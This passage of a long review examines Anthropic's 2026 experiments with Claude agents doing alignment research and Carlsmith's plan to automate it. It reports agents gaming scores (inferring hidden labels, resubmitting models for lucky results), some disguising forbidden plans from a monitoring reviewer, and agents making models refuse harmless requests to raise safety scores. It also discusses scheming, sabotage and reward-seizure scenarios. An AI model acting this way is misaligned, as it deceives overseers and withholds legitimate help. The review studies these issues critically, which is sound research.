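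On 22 language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, PGR was about 0.25, but adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the teacher, raised this to nearly 0.8. Results were worst on the task closest to alignment, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, with a PGR of usually about 0.1. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on this task often rose and then fell during a single pass through the data, as it began to fit the teacher's mistakes.

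Burns and colleagues also ran a small version of the bootstrapping loop, in which each model taught a slightly larger one. This clearly helped with chess puzzles, helped only a little with language tasks, and did not help with predicting preferences.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* whether AI agents could find better methods. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both this paper and the 2023 one. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. Both models are openly available and small enough that each training run took less than two hours.

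The team prepared three tasks, each with a second test on less familiar or harder material.

| Task | Training and first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat answers is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Is this answer to a maths problem correct? | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions |
| Is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

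To set a human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task. In one, the student learned to write criticisms that helped the teacher judge. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task, each in an isolated workspace with no access to the correct labels. Each agent could propose a method, train the student with it and send the student's predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. It could also post its findings on a shared forum and upload its code for the others. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

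The authors tuned existing methods, while the agents started from the authors' code and could invent new ones. Assuming eight-hour days, the two authors worked 112 hours in total and the agents worked 800. Some of the agents' simpler ideas also did well. One method trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with a lower learning rate. It reached 0.68, although it differs only modestly from one of the four baselines, which trained only on confident labels. Part of the agents' lead therefore probably came from a baseline that was easy to improve.

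### How one of the methods works

A method called EM Posterior scored 0.78. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and corrects the labels accordingly:

1. Before any training, ask the student which of two answers, A or B, is better. Repeat this with several prompts and with the answers in both orders, and turn the results into a probability that A is better.
2. For each example, record how confident the teacher was, how strongly and consistently the student preferred one answer, and whether the two agreed.
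3. Use these features to estimate how often the teacher is right on examples of that kind. The method has no correct labels to count, so it chooses the estimates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. Combine the student's probability with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule. The result is a corrected label in the form of a probability.
5. Train the student on the corrected labels, use its new predictions to improve the estimates and labels, and repeat once.

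Suppose the teacher labels B as better, and is equally reliable whichever answer is really better. The table shows what step 4 does to the label.

| Student's probability that A is better | Teacher's reliability | Corrected probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 90% | 31% |
| 52% | 60% | 42% |
| 20% | 60% | 14% |

In the first row, the student clearly favors A and the teacher is unreliable, so the label changes to A. With a more reliable teacher, it would stay B. In the third row, the student barely favors either option, so the method uses the teacher's label. In the last row, both favor B, so the method becomes more confident in B, whether or not B is better.

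Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive but called a few "alien". Their example is Overlap Density, which keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the way the student already groups similar texts. "Alien" seems too strong, because *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) had already used the term "overlap density" for a measure that helps select data. That measure is how often examples contain both an easy pattern that a weak model can learn and a hard one that only a stronger model can. The agent calculated something different, but the paper could have been in Claude's training data.

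### What the people contributed

Each agent began with a short, deliberately vague research direction. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent was directed to use tools for examining a model's internals, and another to change how much weight each training example gets. A second team of nine agents received no directions. These agents soon concentrated on a few similar ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human score, but the team with directions improved faster and finished higher. Each condition had only one team, so some of that difference may have been luck.

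More detailed guidance did not help. In less formal tests during development, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence from proposal to full experiment. When they could choose their own process, they ran small tests of the assumptions behind an idea before running a full experiment. They also did worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, because many of the ideas were similar and others sounded good but didn't work.

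People did more than choose directions, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considers their only meaningful role (Clark 2026, *Import AI 454*). They also chose the problem, built the datasets and decided that PGR would measure progress. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into removing patterns that agents could exploit, and they expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. By their account, the agents took over the crisp part of the work but left much of the fuzzy part to people.

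### Other tasks and a larger model

The team next tried the agents' two best methods on mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code. The 0.94 is arguably better evidence for the best method than the original 0.97, because the agents had not spent 800 hours raising their scores on the mathematics task.

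Wen and colleagues also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data on which chat answers are more helpful. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Sonnet 4's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels, much like the 52% in the table. The team had asked the model to choose between A and B with a single token. They suspect that letting it reason first would produce clearer preferences but have not tested this.

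The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* made this failure its headline and reported that Anthropic had tried the agents' best method. Anthropic's summary says the same, but the technical report identifies the method as EM Posterior, which scored 0.78. If the technical report is right, the method that scored 0.97 has no published test on a production model. The failure would then be weak evidence against that method, but nobody has shown any of the agents' methods working at production scale.

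Nobody seems to have published an independent replication either, although the code and datasets are public and $18,000 is not much for a research group. The nearest outside evidence is from *Automating ML for Science* (2026), in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, improved on published baselines for 20 scientific benchmarks by 10.4% on average. A few very large gains account for much of that average. This result supports the claim that the model can raise a well-defined score, but it is not evidence about weak-to-strong training.

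### Raising the score without solving the problem

Some agents got a high PGR without using the teacher. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. This is a sensible way to check a program, but it doesn't show how to learn from a weak teacher. Agents also used their scores to work out some of the hidden labels.

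Anthropic says it caught and disqualified these entries. But none of the authors had predicted the tricks, and agents found new ones after the authors tried to block the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten over hundreds of hours. The second test on unfamiliar material didn't reliably expose the tricks, because the same patterns often held there too.

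Agents could also train the same method many times with different random settings and keep the best run. Suppose luck gives a method's PGR a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 100 runs will score about 0.125 above the method's average, even though the method is no better. This is over-optimisation again, caused by the agents' search rather than by a training algorithm. Since all the agents could submit as often as they liked, the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high even if nobody cheated. Wen and colleagues accept that their test data had in effect become development data, and they recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

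### Would a general solution help with fuzzy tasks?

The experiment combines the two ways AI could help with alignment research. The agents did empirical research themselves, and they were looking for a better way to learn from flawed human judgement. Reward models learn the same chat task, so a method that worked at full scale could be used directly to train the next model.

Wen and colleagues claim that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would also open up problems whose results nobody can score. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

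1. Agents find a method with a high PGR on tasks where the answers are known.
2. The method also works in other fields.
3. Developers apply it to a fuzzy task, such as planning research projects, with people's imperfect ratings as the weak labels.
4. The resulting model judges plans better than the people who taught it, so its judgements can guide or train agents that write such plans.

Step 3 is difficult because nobody has a set of correct labels for research plans, so there is no ceiling to compare with and PGR can't be calculated. Developers would have to trust the method because it had worked elsewhere. In this experiment, two methods worked on chat and mathematics, but on code one lost half its benefit and the other made results worse. The team could see this difference only because they had correct labels for the code. If the third task had been judging research plans, both methods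 would have seemed equally promising.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't directly measure whether training carries over to a task they can't evaluate. They would need either a theory that predicts when it will, or a better way to evaluate the task. Weak-to-strong training was supposed to provide the better evaluation method. In an August 2026 study of ten alignment failures, Anthropic researchers listed scalable oversight among the hard-to-supervise tasks.

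People's mistakes about research plans may also be harder to correct than the small Qwen model's mistakes about chat. Burns and colleagues warned that future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, which could make human errors easier to imitate. Their students had also learned from human text that often contained the right answers, whereas a superhuman model's knowledge may be harder to draw out. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives bounds on the student's error that depend on how accurate the teacher is and how well the teacher's confidence matches its accuracy. Human judgement is likely to be poor in both respects on hard-to-supervise tasks. If the people and the student share a mistake, such as trusting a confident report of an experiment that had no control group, EM Posterior would make the wrong label more certain, as in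 the last row of the table.

The claim is therefore plausible as a conditional, but "general" has to include tasks on which nobody can check the method. Researchers could test it more directly than they have. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that only experts can judge, or finished research projects too recent to be in a model's training data. Non-experts could rate the plans for such projects, and researchers could train a student on the ratings and compare its judgements with the projects' results. A high PGR on this test, with human teachers and a method the agents had developed on other tasks, would be much better evidence for step 3 than another high score on chat.

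## Claude agents on ten alignment failures, August 2026

In the April experiment by Wen and colleagues, Claude agents looked for a better way to learn from flawed labels. In August, Anthropic gave Claude agents the more direct task of training a misbehaving model to misbehave less. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested them on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, so the agents could check whether a fix had worked without asking a person. The failures include deception, where a model states something it knows to be false, and sycophancy, where it gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

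### How a run worked

The models in need of fixing were small and openly available, with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each failure had a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Four other Claude agents first surveyed earlier research and wrote up each method they found as a recipe. The five agents then repeated these steps for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped rising:

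1. Read the survey, the other agents' results and code, and a briefing that names the benchmarks but shows none of their questions.
2. Choose a method and describe it in a short paper. The agent has no results yet and can't edit the paper later to fit them.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
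5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returns a score.
6. Post the score and code for the other agents, then start a fresh session with only a file of notes.

The ban on copying makes the task harder but more relevant. An agent could probably have made a small model more honest by training it on Claude's answers, but developers aligning the world's most capable model would have no better model to copy. About three-quarters of the agents' methods used the target model's own answers as training data.

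The best method against deception shows how this can work. Google's small model Gemma-2-2B correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but may say Sydney if the user offers a tip for an answer they like. The agent collected Gemma's answers to plain questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. This alone might have taught Gemma to contradict whatever a user added to a question, so the agent included pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. Gemma learned to continue from the true statement and correct the false one.

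### The score

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that training had closed:

gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

On one hallucination benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.577, so raising its score to 0.8 would close 53% of the gap to a perfect score. The April experiment used a similar measure, performance gap recovered, but its ceiling was the score of a fully supervised model.

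The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three shares. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gaps, its score is ∛0.064 = 0.4, compared with an ordinary average of 0.57. If the method closes none of the third gap, its score is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by fixing two benchmarks and neglecting the third.

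Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%. The people who chose the benchmarks therefore did an important part of the research.

The table gives the best score for each failure. These are the scores that Chen, Wen and Kirchner first reported on August 28 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The benchmarks differ between failures, and often the models do too, so a lower percentage does not necessarily mean a harder problem.

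| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
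| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
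| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

### Tests the agents could not see

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, which tested the same kind of misbehaviour with different material. For prompt injection, for example, the held-out test had the model operate software tools. For power seeking, it used new games from a benchmark the agents already knew about, which is a weaker test.

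For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains remained. The largest of these models had only about 14 billion parameters.

They also used Petri, an open-source tool for the kind of automated auditing that Leike describes. Each audit put the target model in a newly invented scenario for one, three or five turns, and a Claude model graded the target's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. In a jailbreak audit, a clear refusal gets 1, and concrete help with the harmful request gets at least 8. The audits are a more independent test than the held-out scores, which the researchers had used to decide which leading method to audit.

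The agents' methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length, but the improvement varied. In three-turn audits, the prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did about as well in the audit as the top-ranked method. Much of the agents' later progress on deception may therefore have improved benchmark scores without making the model more honest elsewhere. The researchers checked only four methods for each of these two failures, so they treat this as an open question.

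### What the capability check allowed

A model that refuses every request would pass many safety tests, so the evaluator also checked general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests was entirely below the untrained model's. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass.

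Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The decline is probably real. Any one drop could be noise, but if training had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times, or somewhat more often because some teams shared a target model. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary for general readers, nevertheless claims that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

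In a separate experiment, teams of 12 agents spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. They tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once, using Petri scores instead of benchmarks. Both models improved on all ten, and fixing one problem rarely made another much worse. But agents often raised the safety score by making the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and added a check, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model. The best rejected submission scored 48 and the best accepted one 22, so without the check the agents would have chosen a much less helpful model.

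### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each idea and trained a model with it three times.

For each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. But for three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. For the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

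The researchers do not call this a direct comparison, because the humans could not test their ideas and improve them. This is a serious disadvantage under the scoring rule, which gives zero to an idea that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but slightly worsens a third. An agent that sees such a score can revise its idea and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

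Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the deception gap and humans 20%. This comparison makes the difference look larger because the 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. Anthropic says the agents' best deception method did only 20% better than the best human idea. Both used the same basic technique, training Gemma to repeat its own honest answers under pressure. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*, a French news report, repeated the 85% and 20% as a comparison between Claude and ordinary human work.

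The cost comparison is more convincing. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the GPUs. The researchers paid people $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for a single idea. Agents this cheap could be worth using even if most of their ideas were worse than a person's.

### Whether people need to choose the direction

The researchers also ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before changing or abandoning it. Both sets of runs reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, because within about 20 attempts their methods were no more varied than those of other teams of agents.

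This differs from the April result, where the team with human directions did better. The August result is stronger evidence because it comes from many more runs. The August agents started with a survey of published research, so people had already influenced what they tried. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on published work. Without internet access, the agents closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap when they had the survey and 20.7% when they didn't. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

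The agents therefore seem able to choose among known ideas without human help. The experiment doesn't show how well they would do on a failure nobody has studied.

### Training a stronger Claude model

The study's most ambitious test had a weaker model align a slightly stronger one, as in the bootstrapping loop. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and the early Opus model scores 158.

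Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score across all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is an impressive result for 60 hours of work, but several things make it less conclusive than it looks:

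- The early model had already received some supervised training with alignment data, so Sonnet 5 did not start from nothing.
- Petri was an independent test in the main experiments. Here it was the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts.
- Sonnet 5 only had to reduce ten measured failures. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* points out that this doesn't show that an automated system can reproduce the whole safety process for a commercial model.
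- The two models were almost equally capable. The loop would have to work many times in a row, and some of the steps might be larger.

### Cheating

After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed any that looked suspicious. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those cases from the results. Most of the cheating was mild. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

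Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and that one was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The attempts to mislead the reviewer matter even though they were few, because people who rely on automated researchers need honest descriptions of what the agents did.

The true rate may be higher than 2.4%, because the reviewer was the same model as the agents and may share their blind spots. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not.

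### A more modest title

The August 28 version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Its abstract also says the methods "largely" preserve general capability and describes the human ideas as "one-shot". The main results are the same.

Another change corrects the argument for why this kind of research is fairly safe to automate. In the first version, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They now refer to benchmarks or evaluations that people specify in advance. The new wording is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and language models graded many of the answers.

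The paper and Anthropic's web summary give different efficiency figures. Both versions of the paper compare Sonnet 5's 2,400 examples with published training procedures for open models. Tülu 3 used about 300,000 pairs of answers (125 times as many), and Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million (over 580 times as many). In late November, the web summary still called the solution "roughly 15,000 times more efficient than our production alignment procedure". Anthropic does not explain the calculation, but if it refers to the number of examples, the production procedure would use about 36 million. None of these comparisons is like for like, because a full training procedure has to do much more than reduce ten measured failures.

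Press criticism has mostly concerned the study's scope. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, an article in a German trade magazine, stresses that ten measurable behaviours do not cover all of alignment. *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*, in the Indian Express, notes that the approach works only as far as the benchmarks reflect what people want.

Clubic also cites Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote a separate study of AI agents doing open-ended research. Those agents gave up on promising ideas too early and ignored outside feedback, though the study evaluated only two papers. The two studies are compatible, because Anthropic's agents could always check a score to see whether an idea was working.

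### What nobody has tested yet

Before agents can improve a score, someone must notice the failure and find a way to measure it. This is hard when failures are rare or appear only in more capable models. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. They also propose a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a full test. Someone would still have to judge whether the test measures the right thing, which is the kind of hard-to-supervise task that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

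Some failures may appear only when a model works on one task for days. In the August study, a team of agents could try about 150 methods because each took around 30 minutes to train. If each method took two days to test, five agents could test only five in that time. The researchers worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities. They suggest training a model to predict which methods will work, so that agents run only the most promising long experiments.

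The study also did not test whether the improvements would survive if a company continued training a fixed model with extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as coding. That training could reward the same shortcuts the fix had removed. Researchers could check this by training one of the small fixed models on unrelated tasks and running the benchmarks and audits again. Anthropic has published the code for the agents' research system, so outside groups could do this too.

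## Carlsmith's proposal to automate empirical work first

Anthropic's agents did well when people gave them a score to improve, but much alignment research has no such score. Carlsmith proposed a way to deal with this in April 2025, more than a year before those experiments. Developers would automate experimental work first, then use a huge amount of it to learn when they can trust AI systems with conceptual work.

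Carlsmith's goal is Leike's alignment MVP, a safe AI researcher at the level of top human experts. He used to ask how hard it would be for people to align a superintelligence by themselves, and now thinks this was the wrong question. An aligned superintelligence would also be an alignment MVP, so building an MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People might be able to build an MVP, which could then help them align a superintelligence, even if they couldn't align one by themselves.

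This is a good argument for trying to build an MVP before a superintelligence. It doesn't show that people could recognise an MVP if they had one, and most of the essay is about that problem.

### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which looks at the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which looks at how the work came about. For example, to find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a physicist could read it and check its claims, while someone who knows no physics could look into the authors' reputations and the peer review.

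Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs an employee has deliberately hidden. The review is still good enough if the manager has separate evidence that the employee isn't hiding any.

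This weakens Leike's reply that people can judge alignment research, since they already judge each other's. People usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to do good research, but they have less evidence that an AI system is, so they may need to check its papers more thoroughly.

Debate, decomposition and AI critics can all strengthen output-focused evaluation, but Carlsmith doubts that they can do so without limit. He imagines a large team of ordinary online workers trying to evaluate new research in string theory. They could split the evaluation into small tasks and listen to AI systems debate the research, and still not understand it well enough to judge it. But an alignment MVP only has to match top experts, so the gap between it and its reviewers would be much smaller than the gap between the physicists and the online workers.

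Researchers have to use process-focused evaluation for whatever reviewers can't check. They could train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it also does well on harder ones that they can still mark. If it does, that is some evidence that it will do well on problems too hard for them to mark. They could also examine the model's internals to find out whether it is trying to do the task properly. A model that is trying can still be wrong, so this evidence is most useful when researchers already know the model is competent.

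### Sorting research by how people can check it

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | They see whether a precise measure has improved | Making a model less sycophantic on a benchmark |
| Normal science | They check experiments, predictions or mathematics | Testing whether training against bad intentions in a model's written reasoning removes the bad behaviour or only hides it |
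| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Working out a safety case or an overall strategy |

The division depends on how research can be checked, not on the kind of thinking it involves. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science here because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Research can become easier to check over time. Carlsmith counts the original debate proposal as conceptual work, although researchers have since tested debate in experiments.

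Carlsmith classes mathematics as normal science because people are fairly good at telling whether a proof is correct. But he counts attempts to formalise agency as conceptual, since checking a proof doesn't show whether its definitions are right.

Carlsmith expects experimental alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, and in some ways easier. Neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, and economists often can't run controlled experiments, but alignment researchers can retrain a model, inspect its internals and test it thousands of times, all at computer speed. Many of their experiments also need less computing power than capabilities research. They could need more if scheming begins in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), because researchers would then have to repeat that compute-intensive stage many times.

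Conceptual research has a worse record. Philosophers and political thinkers have disagreed about the same questions for centuries, and people who forecast the distant future can't check their answers in time. But philosophers agree to some extent on which papers are good, and that may be enough to train a model to write papers of that standard. Carlsmith also found the models of 2025 useful for thinking through conceptual questions. He is more concerned that people won't be able to judge the quality of AI systems' conceptual work than that the work will be bad.

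### From experiments to concepts

The proposal then works like this:

1. Automate empirical alignment research, which people can check fairly well.
2. Use the automated researchers to test and improve methods of evaluation, such as debate, transparency tools and ways to detect scheming.
3. Use the best of these methods to train and check AI systems that do conceptual research.

Carlsmith argues that the proposal isn't circular, because developers may not need much new alignment theory to build an AI alignment theorist, just as they wouldn't need much progress in physics to build an AI physicist. He is only cautiously optimistic, however. Even deciding that an alignment MVP is safe would require a safety case, which is partly conceptual, so people would have to do some conceptual work before they had an MVP to help them.

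Step 2 needs questions that have known answers but resemble conceptual research. Carlsmith suggests several sources:

- Developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce the results with the model's help.
- Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets people find mistakes that they had missed.
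- A model trained only on older data could forecast events that have already happened.
- A model could predict what happens next in a simulated society, and researchers could then run the simulation to find out.

These tests are practical, and automated researchers could run thousands of them to find out which methods help people reach answers that somebody already knows. Applying the same methods to a question like "Will this safety case hold for a much more capable model?" would still be an extrapolation.

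A commenter on the essay argued that such extrapolation could fail even for models that aren't scheming. Like the reporter for the diamond vault, a model may learn to produce research that only looks good to people, and the difference would appear only on hard problems that nobody can grade. Researchers could partly test for this by including problems with known answers that human judges confidently get wrong, and checking whether the model gives the judges' answer.

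Anthropic's 2026 experiments tested step 1 on well-defined tasks. The April experiment was also a search for a training method that might help with step 2. Neither experiment covered step 3.

### What has to go right

Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of working under three conditions. People must be able to evaluate the research, including the conceptual part. They must prevent AI systems from scheming against the research, or get good work out of them anyway. They also need enough time, computing power, data and staff.

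Scheming makes evaluation harder. A manager needs much stricter checks on employees suspected of trying to ruin the company than on employees suspected of polishing their work for a performance review. Even a perfect reviewer can't judge good research that a scheming system withholds. Such a system might also help with capabilities research while sabotaging alignment research, so its success in other fields would be less reassuring.

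In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and plausible that the first AIs capable of doing alignment research well wouldn't be either. If they were, developers might detect the scheming and train it away. As a last resort, developers could use scheming AIs for work that can be checked very strictly, while preventing them from escaping or manipulating people. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and says developers should first look for a different plan. Scheming AIs would be easier to use for experiments and proofs than for conceptual research, because reviewers could no longer rely on evidence about the AI's intentions.

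Carlsmith has no clever solution to the shortage of resources. The field is young, so it has few experts and few examples of excellent work to train AI systems on. Someone also has to do the tedious work of building tools and adapting models to the task. Even a company with an alignment MVP could run out of time if its capabilities research moved too fast, so he still wants developers to be able to slow down.

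### Can anyone check that nothing is missing?

The longest exchange under the essay was about whether normal science is as easy to check as Carlsmith suggests. One commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. Repeating both experiments would only have produced the same two numbers. The commenter attributed the difference to a false assumption behind one of the measurements. That experiment had apparently measured how quickly the chemicals left the gap between the cells, which they can do before any cell reabsorbs them.

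Noticing such an assumption takes conceptual judgement, so the commenter argued that experimental feedback alone can't produce a good AI scientist. John Wentworth holds a similar view of AI research. In a comment collected in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*, he writes that, by default, he assumes researchers who publish empirical machine learning papers aren't measuring what they think they are.

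Carlsmith replied that his categories concern how people check a claim, not how someone comes up with it. It may take insight to suggest that the two experiments measured different things, but once an AI system suggests this, scientists can probably test it.

The commenter then pointed out that a person can usually check an AI system's report that a paper has overlooked something, but not its report that nothing is missing. Suppose half of all papers have a serious omission, and the system never reports one that isn't there. If it catches 80% of the omissions, a paper that it approves still has a 17% chance of containing one. If it catches only 30%, the chance is 41%. Researchers could estimate the catch rate by removing important points from good papers, but the estimate might not apply to omissions that nobody has thought of.

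Carlsmith answered that without scheming, this seems similar to asking a model for a better neural network design, where nobody can be sure that the model has offered its best idea either. He was looking for reasons alignment would be harder to automate than capabilities. The commenter roughly agreed with the comparison, but added that if AI systems need very different methods to become good at conceptual work, they may not resemble today's models at all.

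The comparison in this reply holds, but it is less reassuring in practice because the stakes differ. If a model fails to suggest a better design, the company makes slower progress, whereas failing to mention a flaw in a safety assessment may lead the company to deploy a dangerous model. Carlsmith makes the same point about stakes elsewhere in the essay.

### Capabilities research may be easier to automate

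Another commenter argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. Companies can measure capabilities by revenue, or later by how many chips and how much electricity the economy produces, and they can recover from most failures. Alignment depends on human judgement, and one failure could be irreversible. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible and gave it as a reason for laws or norms that restrain the least cautious developers.

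*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, explains the difference in terms of safe feedback. Medical researchers can test a drug safely but indirectly in a petri dish, or directly on a patient, who might die. A company training an AI trader has intermediate steps. It can start with imaginary money, then use real money, and then let the AI run a business. Each step is more direct and somewhat riskier, but a failure probably won't end the company. Nobody can safely release a misaligned superintelligence to test it, and human approval of alignment research is a poor substitute.

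Carlsmith accepts that researchers can't test a superintelligence by giving it the chance to take over, but he denies that this makes experiments useless. In his example, people who know how Bob behaves can be confident, before handing him a butcher's knife, that he won't stab them with it. This is a fair point about prediction in general, but people have handed knives to many other humans, and nobody has yet given a superintelligence the chance to take over. The comparison is more convincing if each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, because researchers can then keep checking their predictions.

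A third objection challenges one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism, which is that he expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation because they will need it to automate biology, product design and much else. A commenter replied that companies could often manage without it. An owner could give an AI system $100,000 and promise to press a reward button once the account held $1 billion and a year of legal checks had found nothing wrong. If the system could make long-term plans and pursued the reward, the owner wouldn't have to understand any of its decisions. Companies could make enormous profits this way without learning how to judge alignment research. Seizing the button might also be easier for the system than earning the money, and the owner's checks would reveal the seizure too late.

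### Cotton-Barratt's three types

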